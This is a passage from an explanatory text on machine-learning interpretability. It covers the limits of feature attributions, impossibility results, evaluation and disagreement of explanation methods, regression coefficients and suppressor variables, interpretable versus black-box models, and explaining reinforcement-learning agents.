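Anyone who wants to use a model to learn about the world should therefore first check its error on held-out data. But if the test data have the same gaps as the training data, even zero test error doesn't show that the model is right about inputs in those gaps. Suppose the true scores follow f but the bank has trained g. The test error of g is zero, but if applicants with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 start to appear, g will score them 0 instead of 3.

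### From prediction to cause

A model can also generalise well without showing which features cause the target. Molnar and colleagues simulated a target and five features, only two of which caused it. A linear regression explained 94 percent of the target's variance and gave all five features coefficients between 0.32 and 0.34 in absolute value. Fitting a regression does not separate causes from consequences, because a consequence of the target can predict it just as well.

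Some useful features are neither causes nor consequences of the target. Suppose a model predicts an infection from body temperature and whether the patient has taken a medicine that lowers fever. The medicine doesn't cause the infection, but a normal temperature is weaker evidence against infection if the patient has taken it. Statisticians call this kind of feature a suppressor variable.

A partial dependence curve can show a feature's average causal effect on the target if the model predicts well and the other features form a valid adjustment set. Roughly, the other features must account for the common causes of the feature and the target, and must not include anything the feature affects. The analyst has to justify this from knowledge of the subject, because querying the model can't establish it.

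Janzing and colleagues' causal argument for marginal removal doesn't fill this gap, since it concerns only how the numbers entered into a model affect its output. In the two-row example, g ignores x1, and the data are the same whether x1 causes x2 in the world or x2 causes x1. If x1 causes x2, an applicant at (0,0) who acquires x1 will also acquire x2, and her score under g will rise from 0 to 5. If x2 causes x1, acquiring x1 alone will move her to (1,0), an input that neither model was trained on, and her score under g will stay at 0.

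## What feature attributions can and cannot establish

A Shapley value or an Integrated Gradients score compares an applicant's prediction with the predictions for the background data. A feature's score can have the opposite sign to the effect of a small change in that feature, so the applicant can't tell directly from a negative score whether to raise or lower the feature's value.

A feature can have a negative attribution score even when increasing it would raise the prediction. Let a model with one feature be f(x) = x² − x, and let the background values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75 (for example, half are −0.866 and half are 0.866). The average background prediction is then 0.75, and the prediction at x = 1 is 0. The scores must add up to the prediction minus the background average, so the feature scores −0.75. But the slope of f at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = +1, and raising x from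 1 to 1.1 raises the prediction from 0 to 0.11.

The score is correct because the prediction is 0.75 below average, but it is a mistake to infer from it which way to move x.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for flexible models, no way of reading the scores reliably avoids this mistake. Two of their premises are that the attribution method is complete, meaning that its scores add up as in the example above, and that it is linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that the method would give to its own function alone. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions, while LIME and plain gradients do not.

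The user's question is about a neighbourhood of the input, such as incomes within £2,000 of the applicant's. The theorem also assumes that the feature can take any value in a range around that neighbourhood, and that at least one background record lies in the range but outside the neighbourhood. The theorem does not apply to the toy model f = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2 because its features have only two values.

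Finally, for any model in the class of possible models, the class must also contain models that behave the same way inside the neighbourhood and follow straight lines of any slope outside it. Large enough neural networks with ReLU units, which compute functions made of linear pieces, meet this condition.

Suppose the user wants to know whether the prediction rises or falls as the feature increases, and decides from the scores alone. Specificity is the chance of correctly answering "rises" for whichever rising model the user's rule handles worst. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering "falls" for whichever falling model it handles worst. The theorem is that

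specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. Always answering "rises" has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. Both pairs add up to 1, and no rule based on the scores can have a higher sum.

The proof finds models that behave differently near x but get the same score. With the background data from the example above, three simple models do this at x = 1:

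| Model | Prediction at x = 1 | Average over the background | Score | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − x | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | +1 |
| 0.75 − 0.75·x | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| (5/6)·max(0, 0.9 − x) | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |

Anyone who sees only the score must give the same answer for all three models. Such models exist for any score and any two local behaviours, because changing the slopes of the lines outside the neighbourhood changes the background average, and therefore the score, without changing the model near x.

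This is a worst-case result, and typical models might be easier to read. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider the models a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and show that at x = 1 the score and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of them. With n = 2 and the same background data, the signs differ for 31 percent of the models. The sign of the score is hardly more useful here than always guessing that the slope is negative, because 69 percent of these models have a negative slope and nearly all of them get a negative score.

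### Tests on trained networks

Training might favour models whose scores are informative, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets (including credit approvals and the ages of abalone) and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained 10 neural networks from different random seeds and examined the same 20 test examples. To find the true answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction and recorded the network's output.

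They asked whether raising or lowering each feature would increase the output, which matters to someone who wants a different decision. They also asked whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, which matters to someone checking whether the model relies on an irrelevant detail, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, presumably because both questions are about small changes and these methods depend only on the model's behaviour near the input. They also failed in many other cases. No method did noticeably better than chance on the images, but each feature there was a single pixel, and people usually read image explanations by region.

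For the question about direction, the failure comes partly from the rule Bilodeau and colleagues used, which predicted that raising a feature would raise the output if the feature's score was above a threshold. In a linear model, a feature can get a negative SHAP score merely because its value is below average, even though raising it would raise the output. If the values were spread evenly around the average, this rule would do no better than chance even on a linear model. This probably helps explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no value lies below the minimum. Researchers do use scores in this way, so the experiment is good evidence against the practice, but it is weaker evidence about what a more careful reader could learn from the same scores.

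### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply if the analyst knows that the model is linear. In that case, dividing a feature's score by the distance between the feature's value and its background average gives the exact coefficient. The exception is when that distance is zero, because the score is then zero whatever the coefficient. Gradients are reliable for any smooth model if the change in the input is small enough. The proof covers only the marginal version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional removal but say it would need a different proof.

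An analyst who can query the model can also answer a well-defined question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple test of whether small changes to a continuous feature affect the output at all. The analyst queries the model at n random points in the range of interest and answers yes if the output moves at any of them. This test never reports an effect that doesn't exist. If the range has width δ, the effect has size ε and the output changes at most L times as fast as the input, they give the chance of finding a real effect as

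1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92 percent chance. The test needs many more queries when an effect may appear only for particular combinations of several features, because the fraction 2ε/(Lδ), here 0.4, is then raised to the power of the number of features. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90 percent chance takes roughly 20,000 queries. For twenty, the same formula gives about 210 million.

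These figures apply only when the effect peaks well inside the range. If it peaks at the edge, the fraction falls to 0.2, so a 90 percent chance takes 11 queries for one feature and about 22 million for ten.

### Scores for groups of features

People also use attributions to predict what would happen if several features changed together, but when features interact, one score per feature can't exactly predict both the individual and joint changes. In the toy model at x1 = 1, x2 = 1, with zeros for absent features, adding x1 alone raises the output by 3, adding x2 alone raises it by 0, and adding both raises it by 5. Scores of 3 and 0 are right for each feature alone but 2 too low for the pair. Raising them to 4 and 1 corrects the prediction for the pair but makes each individual prediction 1 too high. No scores bring the total error across the three predictions below 2, the size of the interaction.

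You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study this error for larger functions. They call the features "correlated", meaning that the function multiplies them together, though the features could still be statistically independent. One of their functions equals 1 if all d features are 1, and 0 otherwise. For d from 2 to 20, they computed the smallest total error that per-feature scores can have over all the subsets of features an analyst might delete. This total grew by a factor of about 1.94 with each added feature. They prove lower bounds on the error, but offer exponential growth only as a conjecture fitted to these results. But the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so the average error per subset does not grow.

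Scoring groups of features removes the error. In the toy model, a score of 3 for x1 and 2 for the pair (x1, x2) gives the right answer for every subset. You et al. prove that group scores can explain any polynomial exactly, with at most one group for each set of features that the polynomial multiplies together.

For a real model, nobody knows the right groups in advance, so the Sum-of-Parts method learns them. It extends a trained model with a component that selects up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of an image's patches or a text's tokens. It runs the original model on each group with everything else blanked out, then adds up the outputs using learned weights. The weights show exactly how the new model combines its groups, but not how the original model handles a complete input or what it does within a group.

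The new model is also less accurate. On a set of ImageNet photographs, its error rate was 26.7 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for the original model. On a reading-comprehension task, its error rate was 36.6 percent, compared with 31.8 percent for the original. Some of the loss may come from blanking out four-fifths of an input, which creates the kind of off-distribution input discussed in the previous section. You and colleagues call their framework model-agnostic because it works with many kinds of network, but it can't be used with query access alone because it needs gradients and the network's internal encodings.

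They also applied it to a network that estimates properties of the universe from simulated maps of matter. Voids, which are regions with little matter, contributed more to the estimates than dense clusters did, in agreement with an earlier study.

### Judging an explanation without a correct answer

Researchers can check a prediction against the true label, but they rarely have a true explanation to check an attribution against. If a heatmap highlights the snow behind a wolf, the classifier may rely on snow, or the heatmap may be wrong. A heatmap that highlights the wolf may also be wrong, because a method can produce a sensible picture of a model that works in some other way. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation seems to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it describes the model.

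One review covered 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups by how they work. It also lists seven qualities an explanation should have, including fidelity, parsimony and continuity (similar inputs get similar explanations). A method can do well on one quality and badly on another. For example, a method that gave every input the same two scores would be perfectly continuous and very parsimonious but would explain nothing.

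Even measures of faithfulness can favour the wrong method. The common deletion test removes the highest-scored features and measures how quickly the prediction falls. You et al. point out that this rewards models that use only a few features, however faithful the explanation is. The test also needs a rule for removing features, so it tends to favour attribution methods that use the same rule, as in Chen et al.'s loan experiment. Other tests require a known correct explanation or the ability to retrain the model, and most users have neither.

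### Disagreement between methods

Practitioners often run several methods on the same prediction and find that the results conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable and looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

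Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Two lists of five that share three features have a feature agreement of 0.6. Stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank or the same sign. By these measures, six popular methods often disagreed across four real datasets and eight models, which ranged from logistic regression to image networks.

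They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, the participant either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may be measuring different things. For the loan applicant, changing the background data reversed the order of the features even under a single method. Agreement isn't reassuring either, since every complete method gives −0.75 in the one-feature example, but that value doesn't show whether the prediction rises or falls. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question before choosing a method that answers it, which would settle many of these conflicts. An applicant asking what to change needs the effect of particular changes, while an auditor comparing her with other customers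 may want a Shapley value.

### Studies with human users

Explanations are meant to help people, but few researchers test whether they do. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability with a librarian's help. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a method, and 128 of those, or 0.7 percent of the total, reported a human study. A paper that proves a theorem about Shapley values may not need human participants. A keyword search can also miss studies that use other terms, but the true share would be small even if the search had missed several times as many studies as it found.

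Krishna and colleagues cite a study in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. Another study found that data scientists did not understand popular interpretability tools well and could not use them effectively for debugging. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely. Researchers can therefore test an explanation better by checking whether it helps users with a task that has a known answer, such as finding a fault planted in the model, than by asking users whether they like it.

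### Scoring methods against the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes the choice of method a legal question for systems it classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring. Article 11 requires providers to document how the system works, Article 13 requires instructions for interpreting its outputs, and Article 14 requires human oversight. Article 86 entitles people affected by certain decisions to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

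Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability and the absence of false positives. They weighted each property by how firmly they judged each provision to require it, and excluded methods whose scope didn't fit the provision, such as local methods where a whole system must be documented. SHAP scored highest overall for all three sets of provisions, between 0.76 and 0.84 out of 1. For Article 86, it scored 0.80 and anchors came second with 0.68. Applying the same formula to LIME's ratings gives 0.40.

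The ratings are expert judgements. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every rating after reviewing the literature. They stress that the ratings only compare these ten methods and do not prove that any of them complies with the law. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings, but this check did not vary the ratings.

SHAP's ratings are open to dispute. It gets 5 out of 5 for avoiding false positives and for avoiding false negatives, provided its values are computed exactly. But conditional SHAP can give a nonzero value to a feature the model ignores, and marginal SHAP gives zero to an influential feature in a linear model if the applicant's value is average. Lowering those two ratings to 3 would reduce SHAP's score for Article 86 to 0.67, just below the score for anchors. SHAP also gets 4 out of 5 for stability, although Hwang and colleagues found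 that its results differed between runs when they redrew the background data.

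## Linear regression and other models read from their own parameters

The coefficient of income in a linear regression shows how the model uses income, so an analyst can find this out without querying the model. Linear regression is therefore a good test case for model-agnostic methods, because we can compare their output with the coefficients.

### Reading a coefficient

A linear regression predicts a weighted sum of the features, with weights chosen by least squares:

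ŷ = b₀ + b₁·x₁ + … + b_d·x_d.

Suppose an analyst fits house prices in thousands of pounds and gets

price = 50 + 3·area − 2·age,

with area in square metres and age in years. If two houses are the same age and one is a square metre larger, the model prices the larger one £3,000 higher. The coefficient has a unit, here thousands of pounds per square metre. If the analyst enters the areas in square feet instead, it falls to about 0.28, although every prediction stays the same. The size of a coefficient is therefore not a measure of importance.

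A different sample of houses would have given a different coefficient. The standard error estimates how much it varies from sample to sample:

SE(b_j) = σ / √[(n − 1) · Var(x_j) · (1 − R_j²)].

Here σ is the typical distance of real prices from the regression's predictions, n is the number of records, and R_j² is the share of feature j's variance that the other features predict. Suppose there are 101 houses, σ is £40,000, and areas have a standard deviation of 20 square metres. If area and age are uncorrelated, the standard error is 40/√(100 · 400) = 0.2. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimated coefficient, from 2.6 to 3.4. If the analyst drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the coefficient for the whole population of houses.

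If larger houses tend to be newer, with a correlation of −0.9 between area and age, the standard error rises to 0.46 and the interval runs from 2.1 to 3.9. The sample is just as large, but few houses in it help separate the effect of area from that of age.

These intervals assume that the average price is a weighted sum of the included features, and that individual prices deviate from it independently and by similar amounts for cheap and expensive houses. In small samples, the deviations should also be roughly normally distributed. If the 101 houses come from only ten streets, neighbouring prices tend to deviate together, and the ordinary interval is usually too narrow. It is also too narrow if the analyst tried many sets of features and reported the one that fitted best.

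Interactions make coefficients harder to read. The toy model f = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2 is a linear regression if the product x1·x2 is treated as a third feature, with coefficients 3 for x1, 0 for x2 and 2 for the product. The coefficient of x2 is its effect when x1 is 0. If the analyst subtracts 0.5 from both features before multiplying them, the predictions stay the same, but the coefficients become 4, 1 and 2. The coefficient of x2 is now its effect when x1 is at its average of 0.5.

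### What model-agnostic methods return

Partial dependence averages over the contribution of the other features. In a linear regression, that average is a constant, so the curve for feature j is a straight line whose slope is the coefficient b_j, even when the features are correlated.

The marginal Shapley value is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its average, b_j·(x_j − mean of x_j). Fixing feature j changes the average prediction by this amount no matter which features the analyst fixed before it.

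Permutation importance takes slightly more work. Let e be the true value minus the prediction for one record. Replacing x_j with a value x_j′ from a random record changes this error to e + b_j·(x_j − x_j′). The average squared error is then

E[e²] + 2·b_j·E[e·(x_j − x_j′)] + b_j²·E[(x_j − x_j′)²].

The middle term is zero if the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with x_j. Least squares guarantees this on the training data, and it should hold approximately on new data from the same source. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one, so the importance, the rise in squared error, is

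PI_j = 2·b_j²·Var(x_j).

*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) derives the same result and reports its square root. In the house price example, suppose the average house has an area of 90 square metres and is 30 years old, and the standard deviation of age is 10 years.

| Quantity | Area | Age |
|---|---|---|
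| Coefficient, and slope of partial dependence | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley value for a house of 120 square metres, aged 40 | 90 | −20 |
| Permutation importance | 7,200 | 800 |

The average prediction is £260,000 and the prediction for this house is £330,000, so the Shapley values add up to the difference of £70,000. Permutation importance doesn't show the sign of the coefficient, but it doesn't depend on whether the areas are in square metres or square feet.

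The importance of a feature measured by retraining without it corresponds to the t-statistic in the regression output, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. Bladen and colleagues show that the square root of the rise in error after retraining is proportional to the t-statistic. Their derivation assumes equally correlated features and uses a conjectured formula supported by simulations. But the result holds for any linear regression, because removing feature j raises the expected squared error of the best fit by b_j²·Var(x_j)·(1 − R_j²), and the last factor also appears in the standard error. When the correlation between area and age changes from 0 to −0.9, the permutation importance of area stays at 7,200, while its importance under retraining falls from 3,600 to 684.

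These formulas are less exact for random forests, which overstated the importance of correlated features in Hooker and Mentch's simulation. Bladen and colleagues attribute the overstatement partly to how trees choose their early splits. They add that forests tend to understate the importance of these features when the correlation and the coefficients have opposite signs.

### What the coefficient table adds

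An analyst can recover the house-price formula exactly with three queries, but cannot learn the standard errors from any number of queries. Suppose the same formula were fitted to either 101 or 10,001 houses. The standard error of the area coefficient would be 0.2 with the smaller sample and 0.02 with the larger, but the two models would return the same output for every query. An ordinary coefficient table includes the standard errors, so it supports conclusions about the population the houses came from, provided the assumptions hold. A partial dependence plot describes only the fitted model, unless the analyst also refits the model to new samples.

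The t-statistic can also measure a feature's importance. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) proposes measuring importance by how much the feature's partial dependence curve varies. In a linear model, this is equivalent to the size of the t-statistic if the features are independent and spread evenly over the same range. The t-statistic is less useful when a feature appears in several terms, as x2 does in the toy model, where its own coefficient can be 0.

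Coefficients and model-agnostic methods both depend on which other features the model includes. Suppose area and age have a correlation of −0.9 and the analyst leaves age out. The coefficient of area rises from 3 to 3.9, because larger houses tend to be newer and the coefficient now includes part of the effect of age. The slope of partial dependence also rises to 3.9. Both numbers are correct for the new model, but neither is the effect of adding a square metre to a house of a given age.

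### A useful feature unrelated to the outcome

A feature can have a large coefficient even though it is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the outcome is a signal, equal to −1 or 1. An instrument records x1 = signal + noise, and a second instrument records only the noise, x2. The noise is also −1 or 1 and independent of the signal, so there are four equally likely cases:

| Signal (outcome) | Noise | x1 | x2 |
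|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Knowing x2 alone doesn't help predict the outcome, which is equally often 1 and −1 for either value of x2. Knowing x1 alone determines the outcome in only half the cases. But x1 − x2 equals the signal exactly, so least squares gives x1 a weight of 1 and x2 a weight of −1. A feature such as x2 is called a suppressor variable, as is the fever medicine in the earlier discussion of causes.

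Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. An accurate model then subtracts the part of a patient's blood pressure that age explains. This gives age a negative weight, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that older people are less likely to have the disease.

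The coefficient is correct, and the mistake is to forget that it compares records with the same x1. Among those records, the ones with a higher x2 do have a lower outcome. For example, in the two records with x1 = 0, the outcome is 1 when x2 is −1, and −1 when x2 is 1.

Model-agnostic methods don't prevent this mistake. The Shapley values below are for the second case in the table, where x1 is 0, x2 is −1 and the model predicts 1.

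| Quantity | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, and slope of partial dependence | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value, marginal removal | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, conditional removal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Leave-one-feature-out | 1 | 0.5 |
| Slope of the average prediction among records with the same value | 0.5 | 0 |

With marginal removal, the suppressor, x2, gets all the credit for this prediction because x1 has its average value. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived such scores for a more general version with normally distributed noise. LIME and Integrated Gradients also gave x2 nonzero scores, and the nearest counterfactual changed it. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative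 feature.

They found that some methods did give x2 a score of zero. One is the average in the last row of the table, and another measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output. Both use how features vary together in the data, but this makes them poor descriptions of the function. Such an average can rise with a feature that the model ignores, as shown in the discussion of accumulated local effects.

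Whether a nonzero score for x2 is an error depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues add that people use explanations to make discoveries, check models against expert knowledge and choose what to change in the world, all of which require such a relation. This argument is convincing for discovery, but an engineer deciding whether to switch off the second instrument needs to know that the predictions depend on it.

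The proposed definition also excludes too much. Suppose an outcome is 1 if two coin tosses differ and 0 if they match. Neither toss alone is related to the outcome, so the definition would treat both as unimportant, even though together they determine it.

Haufe and colleagues argue that models designed to be readable, including additive models and decision trees, share these limitations. In the four cases above, for example, a tree that predicts the outcome perfectly from x1 and x2 has to use x2 to separate the two cases with x1 = 0.

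### Logistic regression, additive models and small trees

Logistic regression uses the weighted sum to predict the log-odds of a class. The odds are the probability of the class divided by the probability of its absence. Each one-unit increase in a feature with coefficient b multiplies the odds by e^b. With b = 0.69, one more unit doubles the odds, which raises a probability of 50 percent to 67 percent but a probability of 1 percent only to about 2 percent.

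The results for partial dependence and Shapley values therefore hold when explaining the model's log-odds. When explaining its probability, partial dependence is a curve, and a feature's effect on one person depends on that person's other features. The formula for permutation importance doesn't carry over, because the true labels are classes and not log-odds.

Leaving a feature out of a logistic regression can change the other coefficients even if the features are independent. Suppose a treatment doubles the odds of recovery in two groups of equal size, from 50 to 67 percent in one and from 10 to 18 percent in the other. Across both groups, recovery rises from 30 to 42 percent, which multiplies the odds by only 1.72. A model without the group feature would have a smaller treatment coefficient, although treatment and group are unrelated. In a linear regression, leaving out an independent feature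 doesn't change the other coefficients on average.

Generalised additive models replace each product b_j·x_j with a curve f_j(x_j) learned from the data. The analyst reads one curve per feature. Partial dependence gives the same curves, up to a constant, when computed on the scale where the model adds them. These curves cannot reproduce the toy model exactly, because the effect of x2 depends on x1. Extended versions add surfaces for a few selected pairs of features, and one surface for x1 and x2 would be enough here.

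The surfaces make the model harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model of bicycle rentals in which the effect of the hour was spread over one curve and seven surfaces. The paper proposes CALM, which uses several curves for a feature, each with a condition for when it applies. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. An ordinary additive model would average these effects into a single curve. For the toy model, CALM could use a flat curve for x2 when x1 = 0 and one that rises by 2 when x1 = 1.

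A small decision tree handles interactions without extra terms, and the path to each prediction shows the reasons for it. But the order of the splits isn't a reliable measure of feature importance, because trees A and B in the TreeSHAP example compute the same function even though they start with different features.

### Should the explanation be separate from the model?

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argue against always using a readable model instead of explaining a black box, mainly because some tasks need complicated models. To judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, for example, a model has to handle a large vocabulary and word combinations such as negation, and they doubt that a short list of rules could do this accurately.

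They also want to fit the explanation to the reader. They cite one case in which 41 rules were considered overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. When the explanation is separate from the model, the analyst can change its form or length without retraining the model. The explanation can also use different features from the model. For example, LIME can score the words of a sentence that a neural network represents as a list of numbers.

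They also make the practical argument that keeping the explanation separate from the model makes it easier to switch between models and compare them. For example, they used the same kind of bar chart to explain how a logistic regression on single words and a neural network each classified the sentence "This is not bad".

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones. She points out that an explanation with perfect fidelity would be equivalent to the original model, making the original unnecessary. If an explanation model agrees with the original in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user may not know which cases those are. It may also use different features from the original. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended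 on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses only those two could produce the same pattern.

This argument is strong against surrogate models but weaker against methods that measure one property of a model without imitating it. In the house-price model, a partial dependence slope of 3 for area is exact, even though it isn't enough to reconstruct the model. Rudin accepts that such results can be useful but would call them summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

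Some of her other objections concern how people use the scores. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to factor it in, which is hard without knowing how the score works. If clerks mistype 1 percent of its 130-odd inputs, independently of each other, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error. That is a good reason to use fewer inputs, but a linear regression with 130 features would have the same problem.

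The two sides partly agree. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a black box may be unacceptable where the law requires an exact explanation, and that a readable model may be preferable if it is equally accurate. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, accept that low-stakes uses such as advertising probably don't need interpretable models. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how often a readable model is equally accurate.

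### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability requires sacrificing accuracy. Her best-known example is COMPAS, which was no more accurate than a model with three rules based on age and the number of past crimes. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

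Rudin, Chen and colleagues extend the claim to fixed datasets in general. They say that most algorithms perform similarly on tabular data, where each feature is meaningful by itself, and that interpretable models don't generally lose accuracy. They make an exception for very small models, which almost always lose accuracy. For images, sound and text, they recommend neural networks with interpretable parts.

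In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a study designed to compare explanations, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) also compared the average performance of random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines with that of readable models. They turned each explanation method into a predictor by adding up its curves for the separate features. The scores below are AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

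| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes, average of four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive model with spline curves | 0.900 |
| Sum of SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| Sum of partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Sum of accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Sum of LIME curves | 0.845 |

On average, the four black boxes put 8.3 percent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 10 percent for the additive model and 11.7 percent for the linear model. The additive model made about a fifth more ranking errors than the average black box. A team would deploy the best black box for its data, so the gap in practice may be larger. AUC applies only to classification, so these scores presumably come from the eight classification datasets among the study's 13. The published intervals cover only the variation between random splits of the data, not the larger differences between datasets.

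Selbæk and Hammer also prove that if the features are independent, the sum of a model's partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of the model. For the toy model, the sum is −0.5 + 4·x1 + x2, the same as the best linear surrogate. An explanation that uses only these curves therefore leaves out all of a black box's interactions, just as an additive model would. The black box still uses the interactions to predict, which helps its accuracy, but the curves don't fully account for its decisions.

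The comparison in *Interpretability-by-Design* covers more datasets and is less favourable to additive models. XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, beat the additive model on 12 of 14 regression datasets but on only 5 of 10 classification datasets. Where XGBoost did better, CALM's extra curves closed a median of 37 percent of the gap in regression and 31 percent in classification. The researchers did not tune the models to individual datasets, and doing so might change these results.

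Rudin is right that a loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, since additive models were about as accurate as the black boxes on half of the classification datasets. The stronger claim, that interpretable models don't generally lose accuracy on fixed datasets, fits the regression results poorly, at least for additive models. Neither comparison tests her argument that interpretability helps a team improve its data. The grid project is suggestive evidence for that argument, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. A team can measure any loss of accuracy on its own data by training an additive model alongside the black box.

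People can also misread a model that has a readable form. In the CALM study, 25 people looked at plots from a model of bicycle rentals and answered questions about how the prediction would change with the hour. They answered only 54 percent correctly from CALM's curves and 34 percent from the plots of an additive model with surfaces. Everyone saw the two kinds of plot in the same order, so practice may have affected the difference.

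## Reinforcement-learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the situations it will face later. This is unlike a credit model, whose prediction for one applicant doesn't affect who applies next. Researchers train agents to play games, control robots and time traffic lights.

At each step, the agent receives a state, which is a list of features describing its situation, and takes an action. The environment responds with a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions, and π(s, a) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, the total of the rewards still to come:

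G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. The value function v(s) gives the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. The function q(s, a) gives the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Many agents learn estimates of these functions, and the estimates can be wrong.

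### What supervised methods leave out

An analyst can enter a state into a policy and record the action probabilities, so LIME and Shapley values work on policies without modification. But these methods explain one output at a time, and some important properties of an agent don't show in a single output.

The agent's actions determine which states it reaches later. Suppose a surrogate model chooses the same action as the agent in 99 percent of states, which would be high fidelity for a classifier. If its errors are independent, it has only a 37 percent chance of matching the agent for 100 steps, and after one deviation it may reach states that the agent never visits. Background data is also harder to choose, because a different policy would have produced different states.

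An agent may also choose an action for its later consequences. A chess program may give up its queen to force checkmate four moves later, and a list of the important squares on the current board won't show that checkmate.

An analyst may also want to explain an agent's action, the return it earns, or the return it predicts. A feature can matter for one of these but not another.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

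Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate these targets in a framework called SVERL. For a state s, each target assigns a number to every subset C of the features:

| Target | Number assigned to the subset C |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | E[π(S, a) given S_C = s_C], the average probability of action a over states with the same values for the features in C |
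| Outcome | The expected return from s if the agent uses those average probabilities whenever it is in s, and its normal policy everywhere else |
| Prediction | E[v̂(S) given S_C = s_C], the average value estimate over the same states |

The averages weight each state by how often the agent visits it. This is conditional removal with the agent's own experience as the background data. The Shapley formula then divides each target among the features in the same way it would divide a loan score.

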